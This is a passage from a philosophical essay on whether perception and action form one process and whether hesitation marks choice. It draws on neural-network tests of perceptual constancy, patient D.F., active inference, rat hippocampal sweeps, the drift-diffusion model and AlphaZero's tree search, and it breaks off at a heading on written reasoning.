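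The researchers then removed cues. When they recoloured the surroundings to offset the tint of the light, constancy in the indoor scene fell by 76 percentage points for people and 87 for the network. Across all conditions, the network's agreement with people reached 0.76 on a scale where 1 is the level at which people agree with one another. The best of the older algorithms reached about 0.57. Adding coloured objects to the outdoor scene lowered constancy by 14 points for people but 64 for the network, although the researchers caution that the network's scores in this condition are unstable. Still, the network tends to fail where people fail, which suggests that it relies on some of the same cues.

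The evidence about size is weaker. Lu and Golomb (2025), in *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, used 200 photographs to test two networks, ResNet, trained to classify images, and CLIP, trained on images paired with text. They statistically separated each object's real size from its apparent size in the picture and its distance. The late layers of both networks carried information about real size that apparent size and distance could not account for.

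However, each photograph showed a different kind of object, and the real sizes came from people's ratings of each kind, such as ferries in general. The study therefore did not test whether a network treats one object as the same size at two distances. Word2Vec, a program that learns only from text, also carried information about real size (a correlation of 0.19) when the researchers gave it only the objects' names. So the image networks may have learned that ferries are big without being able to tell how big a particular object is by looking.

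In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested constancy more directly. They used photographs, videos and pictures from classic psychology experiments to set about 250 tasks for 155 models that answer questions about images. Mean accuracy was 0.72 for shape, 0.59 for colour and 0.58 for size. Larger models tended to do better, and the best, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (since replaced by newer models), scored above 0.90. Sun and colleagues ask whether this is "functional" constancy, a real stability under physical changes, or only "correlational" constancy, a by-product of what the training data covered. In the correlational case, a model might answer that a distant car is as large as a near one because it has learned from text that cars do not shrink.

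Altered scenes can help decide between the two. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) used artificial scenes with two objects at different distances, and enlarged the farther object while shrinking the nearer one. The Molmo and NVILA models judged the scenes less accurately once the farther object was larger, so they probably relied on the rule that small things are far away. The Qwen model stayed near chance throughout. People also rely on a rule that sometimes misleads them when they look into an Ames room, so doing this does not disqualify a system as a perceiver. But people normally have other cues besides apparent size, and these models seem to have made little use of them.

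### Whether passing would satisfy Burge

Burge's "certainly sufficient" suggests that a network that passed every such test would perceive. The colour network already gives a stable output as the light changes, and it can be wrong about the surface. An explanation of what it has learned would have to mention surfaces as well as pixels.

But Burge was writing about animals. He defines perception as "objective sensory representation by the individual", as quoted by the philosopher Henry Taylor, and it is not clear that a network is an individual in his sense. An animal's visual system produces a percept, but the percept belongs to the whole animal, which uses it to eat, find its way and escape danger. The colour network is more like a visual system without an animal. If only something with primitive agency can be an individual, then nothing can represent without being able to act, although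 something can still act without representing, as the bacterium does. Burge insists that perceiving is not a practical capacity, which counts against this strict reading but does not rule it out.

For Burge, what a percept is about depends partly on how the animal or its ancestors causally interacted with the environment. The colour network's standard of accuracy came from researchers, who chose surface colour as the right answer, and it learned from computer-generated images, so no real surface ever affected it. (The people in the experiment also looked at computer-generated lizards, but their visual systems had developed among real things.) A critic could therefore say that the network's outputs have only derived intentionality. A robot that used such a network to steer by its camera would have a better claim to be an individual and to have states about the things around it.

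## Accounts that treat perception and action as one process

When a robot steers by its camera, each turn changes what the camera picks up next. An animal's movements likewise change what it perceives, and some philosophers and psychologists conclude that we should not ask whether perception or action comes first. They reject what the philosopher Susan Hurley called the input-output picture, in which perception runs from the world to the mind, action runs from the mind to the world, and thought connects the two. Their accounts differ in how closely they join perception to action.

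### Gibson: perceiving what one can do

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea of affordances, which Fulda applies to bacteria. Gibson wrote in 1958 that a potential path "affords the kind of locomotion for which the animal is equipped", so the same rock face may be a path for a goat but not for a cow. On his theory, animals perceive such possibilities. Henri Bergson had earlier described perception in similar terms, as possible action.

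Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances directly, without building an internal representation of their surroundings. Surfaces structure the light around an animal, and this structure changes in regular ways as the animal moves. As you walk towards a doorway, its image expands in a pattern that depends on where the doorway is and how you are moving. Gibson thought that such patterns contain the information an animal needs to move around.

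Burge's vase seems to count against this, since the angle the vase fills does not determine its size. Gibson's followers can answer that the problem arises only with a single still image, and that someone who walks around the vase receives much more information. The Ames room fools people who look with one eye through a fixed peephole, but it is much less convincing to anyone who can move around inside. Still, the person at the peephole makes a mistake, and a theory without internal states that can be wrong needs another account of what that mistake is.

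In *What Animals Can Do* (2024), Read and Szokolszky base an account of agency on Gibson's theory. An animal and its surroundings together produce the pattern of light that the animal perceives, but only the animal acts in producing it. They restrict this kind of agency to animals because an animal can refrain from acting. They regard a plant's movement towards light as a metabolic process, and a plant cannot refrain from metabolising. But animals cannot stop metabolising either, so the claim that plants do not initiate their movements still needs an argument. Bacteria also pose a problem for the restriction, because Read co-wrote an earlier analysis of *E. coli* as directly perceiving chemical gradients. If that analysis is right, animals are not the only organisms that perceive.

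### O'Regan and Noë: knowing how things change as one moves

Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001 that to perceive is to explore one's surroundings using knowledge of "sensorimotor contingencies". Noë defines these in *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence* (2015) as patterns in how sensation depends on movement. For example, things look larger and sound louder as you approach them. The knowledge is practical and mostly implicit, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. On this view, you see a vase as having a certain size because you grasp how its appearance would change if you moved.

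In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) models perception on the way a blind person explores a cluttered room by tapping. The person perceives the room over time, through skilled movement, and Noë argues that seeing works the same way. He accepts that the brain very likely contains representations, but denies that perceiving consists in constructing them.

The theory predicts that someone who lacks the right practical knowledge could have visual sensations and still be unable to see. Noë calls this experiential blindness, and finds examples among people who were born with cataracts and had them removed as adults. When surgeons took off one such patient's bandages, he heard a voice and turned towards a blur. He worked out that the blur must be a face only because he knew that voices come from faces. Noë concedes that this case is not conclusive, because years without patterned light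 may have stunted the patient's visual system and made his sensations abnormal.

He therefore puts more weight on experiments with distorting goggles. In Ivo Kohler's experiments, published in 1951, one wearer saw walls slant down towards the road and a truck begin to bend, although the light reaching his eyes was sharply focused. Wearers of goggles that swap left and right eventually adapt if they move about actively. Things on the left look as if they are on the left again, even though they still stimulate the parts of the eye and brain that normally respond to things on the right. Taking the goggles off then disrupts vision again.

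This is good evidence that how things look depends on learned connections between movement and sensation, but weaker evidence for experiential blindness, because Kohler's wearer could still recognise trucks and trees. It seems more natural to say that he saw a truck that appeared to bend than that he had partly stopped seeing.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the role of movement. They raised kittens in the dark and placed them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and its movements pulled the other along, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. The experimenters then put the kittens on a "visual cliff", a surface with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, while those that had been pulled along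 showed no sign of doing so.

In a follow-up study in 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague gave each kitten both kinds of experience, uncovering one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens later succeeded on the cliff when they used the first eye and failed when they used the second. A general fear of moving could not explain this, because it would have affected them whichever eye they used.

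A difference in attention might explain it, however. In 1988 Walk and colleagues gave some kittens that could not walk about something interesting to watch, toy cars racing on a track, and these kittens learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one. The passengers in the original carousel may have failed because they had little reason to look. (The kittens watching the cars could move their heads, so they were not wholly passive.)

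Held's experiments on human adults are harder to explain by attention. People wearing prisms that shifted their view adapted when they walked, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair or even when they controlled the wheelchair themselves. This suggests they had to learn how the view changed with each step, which is the sort of knowledge O'Regan and Noë have in mind. But other researchers found adaptation after passive movement, and some found it with no movement at all.

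Even if Held was right, his results support a weaker claim than Noë's. They suggest that an animal must move to learn to see, whereas Noë holds that knowledge of movement is part of seeing itself. He compares movement, on the view he rejects, to a boxer's training, which may be indispensable to a good left hook without being part of the punch. That view would also explain why the passenger kittens failed.

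Another objection is that paralysed people can still see, which they could not do if perceiving were literally a way of moving. Noë can reply that a perceiver must possess sensorimotor knowledge but need not always use it. Someone who loses the use of their limbs in an accident still knows how things would look from further to the left. But this reply weakens the claim that perceiving is something we do, since the paralysed person may be doing very little. A harder case would be someone who had never been able to move anything, including their eyes. Noë's theory seems to imply that this person could not see, which is far from obvious.

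The same requirement would rule out most vision networks. A network trained on a fixed set of pictures resembles the passenger kitten, except that it does not even see a continuous scene. Noë could therefore discount its results on tests of constancy because it lacks sensorimotor knowledge, whereas Okrent can discount them because it lacks goals.

### D.F.: grasping without recognising shape

In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged the brain of a 34-year-old woman known to researchers as D.F. She could still see colours and textures, but could no longer recognise objects by their shape. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) reported in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* that she could nevertheless guide her hand and fingers accurately to the same objects.

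Her performance with a slot shows the contrast clearly. The experimenters set a large slot at different angles, and her reports of the angle bore little or no relation to the real one. When she posted a card through the slot, though, her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it started to move, according to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*

*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reviews studies of patient DF using wooden blocks of equal surface area but different widths. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap between them was essentially unrelated to the width, whereas healthy people showed the width almost perfectly. When she reached to pick up a block, her hand opened wider for wider blocks well before she touched them, though this adjustment was slightly but significantly smaller than in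 healthy people.

Milner and Goodale explain this by two pathways in the brain. In their theory, the ventral stream, which runs to the lower side of the brain, produces the visual experience by which we recognise things, while the dorsal stream, which runs to the upper back part, controls actions such as grasping. D.F.'s damage is worst in the ventral stream, though she has some in the dorsal stream. *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape* describes a patient with the opposite problem, who could tell irregular shapes apart but misplaced her fingers when she picked them up.

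Schenk (2012), in *No Dissociation between Perception and Action in Patient DF*, argued that D.F. depends on touch to make up for her poor vision. When he used a mirror to show her a block where there was nothing to touch, her grip no longer matched the block's width. Whitwell and colleagues reply that reaching for something that is not there is only pretending to grasp. D.F.'s grip also stops matching the block's width after a delay of two seconds, while healthy people's grip still matches after thirty, presumably because they can remember how the block looked and she never saw its shape. Whitwell and colleagues are defending their own theory, but they also found that healthy people's grips changed in the mirror task to resemble their deliberate estimates of width, which supports the idea that the task is not ordinary grasping.

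### What D.F. means for the three accounts

D.F.'s case fits Nanay's account best. Something in her has to register the block's width, or her hand would not open correctly, and Nanay holds that the pragmatic representations that guide action are usually unconscious. He does not identify these representations with the dorsal stream, partly because it interacts with the ventral stream at many points.

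Nanay also finds signs of the same split in healthy people. A poker chip surrounded by smaller chips looks larger than an identical chip surrounded by bigger ones, but people who reach for it open their hands to nearly the right width. He acknowledges the criticism that people compare two chips when they judge size but deal with only one when they grasp it. He replies that other illusions show the same pattern.

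Nanay's main argument that these states are perceptual also uses goggles. People wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left can, after some practice, throw a ball into a basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn. According to Nanay, the basket looks the same throughout the relearning, and their beliefs about where it is do not change either. If the state guiding the throw were non-perceptual and based on experience and belief, nothing would explain why it changed. He concludes that it is an unconscious perceptual state. However, the change might be in the commands to the arm and not in any representation of the basket. Noë would also question the premise that the basket looks the same, since he thinks that adaptation changes how things look. Kohler's goggles disturbed vision much more than a sideways shift does, so Nanay and Noë may each be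 right about their own cases.

D.F. is a difficulty for Noë because she has skill in dealing with shapes but does not see them. He could answer that she has the wrong skill, since she can fit her hand to a block but may not know how its outline would change if she walked around it. Gibson's account fits part of her behaviour. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* suggests that D.F. can still pick out affordances, since she grasps things well, but notes that she fails to hold objects by the part best suited to using them. Some affordances may therefore depend on recognising what a thing is.

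The case of D.F. is also a reason to doubt that perception and action are a single process, since one kind of vision can fail while another still guides the hand. Nanay's theory allows for this, because he claims only that perception is sometimes *for* action. He gives the example of someone on a bench admiring a landscape, whose perception is not for action. Ruth Millikan goes further with "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which describe a situation and prescribe a response at once, as a shout of "Dinner!" does. Nanay prefers to separate the two. On his view, a pragmatic representation registers where a cup is, and a separate component moves you to pick it up.

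### Active inference

Active inference, a theory from neurobiology associated with Karl Friston, makes the most ambitious attempt at unification. It treats perceiving and acting as two ways of reducing one quantity, called free energy:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the system senses, s is the hidden state of the world that produced it, and q(s) is the system's current estimate of that state. The probabilities written with p come from the system's model of the world. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current estimate is from the estimate the model supports given o, and is zero when they match. The second term is larger when o is less probable under the model.

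Suppose a system expects to sense warmth with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, and it senses cold. Under its model, the probability that a window is open, given the cold, is 0.95, but its current estimate is only 0.5. The first term is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83. The second is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Free energy is therefore about 3.13 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

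The system can reduce free energy by perceiving, that is, by changing q. Once it puts the chance of an open window at 95 per cent, the first term falls to zero and 2.30 nats remain. Changing q again cannot reduce this remainder, because the system has already sensed the cold. But it can act to change what it senses next. If it heats the room until it senses warmth, and its estimate is again accurate, free energy falls to −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

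The example works only because "expects" has two meanings. If the system learned from a long winter that cold was normal, and raised the probability of cold to 0.9, then sensing cold would have a surprisal of only 0.11 nats and the system would have no reason to turn on the heating. It will keep heating the room only if its expectation of warmth persists despite evidence to the contrary, and in that respect the expectation is more like a desire than a prediction. Theorists disagree about whether to treat such expectations as a separate kind of state. If they are separate, the theory uses one measure for perception and action but keeps the traditional division between beliefs and desires.

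### Active inference as a test of agency

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston (2026), in *Active Inference*, keep that division and propose using the theory to profile agency in AI systems. Drawing on Davidson, they require that an agent's actions come from its beliefs and desires, that they follow rationally from its model of the world, and that an observer can explain them by tracing them to those beliefs and desires. An active-inference system chooses the actions it expects to lead to the least free energy, which favours actions that bring preferred observations or reduce uncertainty.

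They illustrate this with a simulated maze. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, placed at random. The system can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it is stuck there and keeps getting the same result. Wilson and colleagues score its agency by "empowerment", which measures how much difference its choice of action can make to what it observes next:

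Empowerment = max I(A; O)

I is the mutual information, in bits, between the action A and the next observation O, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing an action. At the start, left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option. Visiting the cue is the second option, so the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the system has visited the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, and the score rises to log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Inside an arm, every action has the same result, so the score is zero. Wilson and colleagues call these three situations intermediate, high and low agency.

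One system can receive all three scores in two moves. If it visits the cue and then takes the cheese, its score goes from 1 bit to 1.585 bits and then to zero, but it would be odd to say that a mouse stops being an agent when it reaches the cheese. Empowerment measures how much control is available from a position, but it does not show whether anything in that position is an agent. Counting only the actions that the system would actually choose gives even odder results. As Wilson and colleagues point out, a system that wants cheese would then always score zero, because it would always go to the cue and then to the cheese.

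The rationality requirement does not help to identify agents either. Wilson and colleagues say that rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model", and attribute any strange behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in that model. But a thermostat also counts as rational on this view if we describe it as preferring 20 degrees. They tested no working AI system. To apply their account to a system that was not built on these principles, a researcher would first have to decide which of its states were beliefs and which were preferences.

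The researcher would also have to decide what counts as an observation. A standard software version of the maze has 24 possible observations, and the system already has the maximum score before it visits the cue. Wilson and colleagues designed a simpler maze for this reason, and suggest counting only the observations that the system has preferences about.

In 2022, the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more general objection to how active inference separates a system from its surroundings. The theory uses a "Markov blanket", a set of variables between inside and outside. Once the values of these variables are known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. Some theorists treat the blanket as the real boundary of an agent. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that it is a feature of the model, because where it falls depends on which variables the modeller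 chose and how the modeller connected them. One can model a thermostat as a system that acts on a heater, or the thermostat and heater together as a system that acts on a room, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either model.

A defender could say that some boundaries exist whatever model we use, such as the membrane that a bacterium builds and repairs. This is plausible, but then the membrane separates the bacterium from its surroundings and the formalism only describes that separation, which enactivists who start from living things would welcome. A language-model agent has no membrane. If we draw the boundary around the network alone, its file of notes is part of the world it acts on. If we include the file, writing a note is a change inside the system, more like remembering than acting.

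## Hesitation as a sign of choice

The accounts discussed so far leave out the time between perception and action. A knee jerks as soon as a doctor taps it, but someone deciding whether to cross a busy road may wait at the kerb. Hesitation is an interval between perceiving and acting in which more than one course of action remains open. Some philosophers think it shows where choice begins, but it is hard to say how it differs from being slow.

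### Bergson: from reflex to choice

In *Matter and Memory* (1896), Henri Bergson compares reflexes with voluntary action. In a reflex, a stimulus travels along a nerve to the spinal cord, which sends a movement straight back to the muscles. In voluntary action, the stimulus goes to the brain first, then down to the same motor cells in the spinal cord that the reflex would have used. Bergson argues that this detour allows choice. The brain's cells connect one stimulus to many possible movements, so the brain can send it on to any of these or hold it back. He compares the brain to a telephone exchange, whose job is "to allow communication, or to delay it". On this view, the brain is more complicated than the spinal cord but does the same kind of work, and neither makes pictures of the world.

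Bergson proposes as a law that the range of an animal's perception grows with its freedom over when and how to respond. A jellyfish has to touch its prey to detect it, and then has to respond at once, so its stinging cells serve for both perceiving and acting. An animal that can see or hear responds to things that are still far away, which gives it time before it has to act.

According to Bergson, every piece of matter is affected by everything around it and passes all these influences on. A living body lets most of them through and picks out the ones it could do something about. Perceiving a thing therefore adds nothing to it and leaves out whatever does not matter to the body's possible actions. As evidence, Bergson imagines cutting the nerves that run from the senses to the brain. The world and nearly all of the body stay as they were, but perception vanishes. He reasons that the cut has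 only interrupted a path from stimulus to movement, and concludes that perception concerns possible action. This is not decisive, because the cut also interrupts a supply of information, so someone who thinks that perception is for knowing would expect the same result.

Bergson holds that conscious perception appears when a stimulus does not lead to a necessary movement, and fades when an activity becomes automatic. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), he treats consciousness as the difference between what a creature could do and what it is doing. In a sleepwalker the difference is close to zero, but an obstacle can bring consciousness back.

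Bergson can reply to the objection that a patient held down in a dentist's chair has no choice but is intensely conscious of pain. The patient is ready to pull away and cannot, so the difference between possible and actual movement is large. The patient D.F. also gives his view some support, because her grip matched a block's width only when she reached for it without delay. At least in her case, conscious vision of the shape was not needed for an immediate response but apparently was for a delayed one.

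A telephone exchange connects the line that a caller asks for. Bergson says that the brain's connections are chosen, but his comparison with an exchange does not explain what chooses them.

### When habit stops working

John Dewey's *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) describes what happens during the interval. Dewey thought that people act mostly from habit and deliberate only when something blocks a habit, such as another habit or a new impulse. Someone who finds the bridge on their usual route closed has to stop and try out possible courses of action in imagination, which Dewey called a "dramatic rehearsal". Imagined mistakes, unlike real ones, can be taken back. When one of the imagined courses reconciles the person's competing tendencies, the rehearsal ends and they act. The choice comes from competing preferences that the person already has, so Dewey needs no separate chooser to explain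 it.

Dewey treats hesitation as a problem that deliberation solves, but Alia Al-Saji values it because it can interrupt habits of seeing. In *When Thinking Hesitates* (2012), she takes up Bergson's remarks on tools in *Creative Evolution*. An animal's organs fit its needs closely, but a manufactured tool fits them imperfectly, and this leaves a gap between need and action in which a person can notice other things to do. Al-Saji argues that hesitation holds this gap open. Habit repeats the past automatically, whereas someone who hesitates can remember the past as past and see the present differently. In a talk, *The Power of Hesitation* (2013), she applied this to racializing habits of seeing, which limit how a person can respond to others. For example, a man who tenses when a stranger approaches may, if he hesitates, notice that the stranger has done nothing threatening.

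He may also hesitate and then cross the road anyway. Al-Saji is therefore best read as claiming that hesitation makes change possible without guaranteeing it.

Al-Saji also follows Bergson in denying that possibilities exist ready-made before someone chooses among them. When asked what the great play of the future would be like, Bergson answered that if he could conceive it, he would already have written it. This view of possibility poses a difficulty for any account that treats hesitation as comparing options one already has.

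### Deliberation as the mark of an agent

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* comes closer to a test for agency than Bergson, Dewey or Al-Saji, who do not offer one. Many biologists and philosophers count an organism as an agent if it can direct its behaviour towards goals. The paper objects that a robot lawnmower does this too, and that the explanation of its behaviour lies with its designers. Natural selection may have designed an insect in much the same way. If evolution has given the insect a rule B = f(Γ), which fixes its behaviour B for every combination of sensory inputs Γ, then evolution has "pre-decided" what the insect will do, even if it pursues goals very effectively.

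On the paper's account, an organism causes its own behaviour when its goals compete, nothing it has inherited settles which should win, and it settles the matter itself. The organism is then like a judge who weighs the details of a case before choosing a sentence. A judge at a show trial does not deliberate, because the result is fixed in advance. Nor does a judge who applies a table that takes 25 per cent off the sentence for three attenuating factors and 30 per cent off for four, because whoever wrote the table has already done the deliberating.

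The paper's main biological example is a grazing gazelle approached by a lion. At a certain distance the gazelle stops and stands alert, neither eating nor fleeing. Evolution has made food and safety important to it but, on this view, has not fixed its response to this exact combination of hunger, grass and lion. The gazelle breaks the tie by running or going back to grazing. Unlike Steward, the paper does not require the outcome to be undetermined. If nothing the gazelle sensed had tipped it one way, the paper would class its movement as random, not as a decision.

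A rock balanced on a ridge can also fall either way until the wind tips it. The paper replies that Newton's laws have pre-decided the rock's fall, whereas the question about the gazelle is whether natural selection has pre-decided its flight. But the laws of physics apply to the gazelle too, so this reply holds the rock to a stricter standard. A better reply would be that the rock has no goals to weigh. That would make goals necessary for agency again, although the paper could still deny that they are sufficient.

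The automaton is a harder case, because natural selection might have given the gazelle a rule for breaking ties, such as "act on whichever drive is stronger" or "move and look again". The paper accepts that an animal could follow such a rule and only seem to deliberate, and says we have to judge case by case. However, it describes the gazelle's own weighing as a competition in which the most strongly activated mechanism counts most, which sounds very like the first rule. Such a rule would also cover combinations of hunger and danger that no gazelle had met before, so the novelty of a situation does not show that evolution left the decision open.

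The paper also cites a result from computer science that some decision problems with incomplete information are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. This gives its argument little support, because the result concerns finding the best plan in general, and an animal can follow a simple rule that is often good enough.

The paper's two case studies do not settle whether hesitation is a sign of choice. Peahens respond to at least six visible features of a peacock's train, and no single feature predicts which males they will accept. In one study a single peacock mated nine times, and nobody knows why. These findings are consistent with deliberation, but also with a complicated inherited rule that researchers have not found. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards the amino acid aspartate and away from metal ions, and it sometimes pauses when these signals conflict. The paper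 takes the pause as a sign of competing goals, and says that only detailed study of individual bacteria could show whether evolution has determined how the pause ends.

### Rats at a choice point

In rats, researchers can record brain activity while the animal is choosing. A rat at a fork in a maze often turns its head from side to side, looking down each path. The psychologist Karl Muenzinger called this vicarious trial and error, as if the rat were trying each route without taking it. Edward Tolman studied it in rats that were learning to tell a black curtain from a white one. According to *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, he found that the head-turning increased while the rats were learning and decreased once they knew the task well.

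*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports that animals also hesitate when the outcomes differ only a little, when the rewards change and when the evidence conflicts. They stop hesitating when a simple routine works, such as always turning left at a certain cue. Dewey would have predicted much the same. But a rat that looks both ways may only be gathering information about what is in front of it.

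The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains "place cells", each of which usually fires when the animal is in a particular place. Once researchers know which place goes with which cell, they can estimate the animal's position from the cells that are firing. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded groups of these cells in CA3, one region of the hippocampus, while rats ran through a maze made of several T-junctions. At the junction where a wrong turn set the rat back the most, the estimated position moved ahead of the rat, first down one path and then down the other.

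These sweeps occurred while the rat was turning its head, and the firing lasted about half a second, according to *Observing rat brains as they look to the future* (Bownds, 2007). They ran ahead of the rat more than behind it, so they were probably not memories of the route it had just taken. *The hippocampus and exploration* interprets them as a way of retrieving information from memory when familiarity alone is not enough for the rat to decide what to do.

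Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a faster pattern. As rats ran towards a fork, hippocampal activity switched between representing one upcoming path and the other eight times a second. The rats did not have to stop for this to happen.

There is good evidence that something in a rat represents each path open to it, but it is less clear that the rat compares them. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* describes the leading theory, in which the rat predicts each path's outcome and then evaluates that outcome based on what the rat currently wants. Cells in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, respond both to rewards and to cues that predict them, as the theory requires. But researchers know little about how an expected outcome becomes linked to a particular action.

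It is even more doubtful whether the activity affects the choice. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the alternation grew stronger near the fork but did not seem to directly control which way the rats went. Damage to the hippocampus reduces head-turning in some tasks, according to *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors*. This links the region to the behaviour but does not show that a sweep down either path ever made a rat go left or right.

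### A simpler explanation of slowness

A very simple mechanism also takes longer over hard choices. Roger Ratcliff introduced the drift-diffusion model into psychology in 1978, and researchers often use it for quick decisions between two options, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. The model keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. The total drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v, while random noise of strength σ pushes it up and down. When it reaches +a the system gives one answer, and when it reaches −a it gives the other. If +a is the correct answer, then:

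Mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/σ²)

Probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/σ²))

When a and σ are both 1, strong evidence (v = 2) gives a mean time of 0.48 units and 98 per cent accuracy. Weak evidence (v = 0.2) gives a mean time of 0.99 units and only 60 per cent accuracy. Doubling the threshold a in the second case raises accuracy to 69 per cent but nearly quadruples the time, to 3.80 units. An observer might well describe the first system as confident, the second as hesitant and the third as cautious, although all three follow the same procedure and differ only in the values of v and a.

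The main objection to treating hesitation as a sign of choice is that the gazelle's pause might be the time its brain takes to reach a threshold. Rats turn their heads most when outcomes are similar or cues conflict, which is when v, the rate at which evidence accumulates, would be small.

Tolman's curtains are harder to explain with the simple model. An untrained rat has no evidence about which curtain is correct, so v is zero and its decisions should be slowest at the start and then get faster. But Tolman found that head-turning rose before it fell. This behaviour does not rule out the model, because head-turning may not measure decision time, or the threshold could rise as the rat learns that mistakes have bad consequences. The sweeps are better evidence against the model, because it contains only one running total and nothing in it corresponds to activity that runs down one path and then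 the other.

The model does not rule out deliberation, though. The evidence it accumulates could come from imagined outcomes as well as from dots on a screen. In that case, the running total would be how an animal compares its options.

### What hesitation needs besides delay

For a delay to count as hesitation, the system should represent at least two courses of action and compare them, and the comparison should be able to change what it does. Nobody would say that a thermostat hesitates when a timer makes it wait five minutes after the room cools before turning on the heating, because what it will do is settled from the start and nothing that happens inside it during the wait can change that.

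The requirement to represent alternatives excludes the thermostat. It also excludes the bacterium if Burge is right that bacteria represent nothing, so a pause caused by conflicting signals would not be enough. The drift-diffusion model is a borderline case. When it is used to judge moving dots, its total represents the balance of evidence about them, and only the designer's choice of thresholds connects that total with pressing one button or another. Al-Saji could object that people often hesitate before they have any alternative in mind. We can allow for this by requiring only that the system be able to form alternatives before the interval ends.

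Comparison matters because a system might represent two paths and then pick one at random. To compare food with safety, a gazelle needs a way to weigh one against the other, and which one it pursues has to depend on the result.

The comparison must also affect the action, in that the system would have acted differently if the comparison had come out differently. A judge at a show trial may carefully weigh the arguments on both sides, but he fails this condition because the sentence would be the same whatever he concluded. A deterministic system can meet the condition, just as it can have alternative possibilities on List's reading. Researchers can also test for it. If they disrupted the sweep down one path, or changed what the rat expected to find there, and the rat's choices shifted accordingly, that would be strong evidence that the sweeps contribute to the choice.

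None of these conditions specifies how long the interval lasts. If a rat can represent both paths within a quarter of a second while still running, it might compare them and choose before an observer notices any pause.

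## Whether machines hesitate: search, delay and withholding

Many neural networks cannot take longer over a hard case. An image classifier applies the same layers in the same order whether the picture shows a dog in sunlight or a grey shape in fog. The network inside a Go program likewise gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, perhaps 0.8 for one move and 0.2 for another.

This does not satisfy all three conditions on hesitation, because there is no interval in which both moves stay open. The two numbers do stand for two courses of action, and a program that played the move with the larger number would have played the other if the numbers had been reversed. But the network produces both numbers together at its last step, so it cannot examine the position further even if they come out at 0.51 and 0.49.

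### Searching beyond the first preference

AlphaZero does not rely on a single pass. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations one at a time. In each simulation, the program follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, uses the network to estimate how good that position is, and updates an average for every move along the line. At each step it follows the move with the highest score:

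Score = Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Q is the average estimate for the move so far, and P is the probability that the network first gave it. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, N is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. According to *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024), AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and MuZero use the same rule. As the search returns to a move, the score depends less on P and more on Q, as *Chess AI* (2021) notes.

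Suppose c = 1 and N = 10. Move A has P = 0.8 and an average of 0.3 after 8 tries. Move B has P = 0.2 and an average of 0.6 after 2 tries. Then A scores 0.3 + 0.8 × 3.16/9, or about 0.58, and B scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 3.16/3, or about 0.81. The search tries B next, although the network gave A four times the probability.

AlphaZero uses the score only to choose which move to examine next. When the simulations run out, it plays the move it has tried most often (*AlphaViT*, 2024), so if the search stopped here it would still play A. If both averages stayed the same, however, the next seven simulations would all go to B, which would then have nine tries to A's eight. If B's average had been 0.1 instead of 0.6, its score would have been about 0.31 and the search would have returned to A.

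This seems to meet all three conditions. The program keeps a separate record for each move, compares the records, and would have played differently if the comparison had come out differently. Burge might deny that the records represent anything, but they can at least be wrong. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that search improves on the network's choices only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

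How long a program takes to move is a poor guide to whether it is hesitating. The version of the program that *AlphaViT* describes plays after a set number of simulations, so it may search as long for an obvious reply as for a difficult one.

The programmers chose the formula for weighing the moves and left the weighing to the program. Part of the formula is a rule of thumb. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) notes that the √N term departs from an older and better-grounded rule, which uses √(log N). A defender of the deliberation model might object that the programmers have done the deliberating, like whoever wrote the judge's sentencing table. But the author of a sentencing table can read off the sentence for any case, whereas the programmers would have to run the search to find out whether it favours A or B.

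The results of search can also become something like habit. AlphaZero trains its network to match the outcome of its searches, so a move that once took many simulations to find may later get a high probability from a single pass through the network. Tolman's rats similarly turned their heads less once they knew the task.

### Whether written reasoning makes a difference

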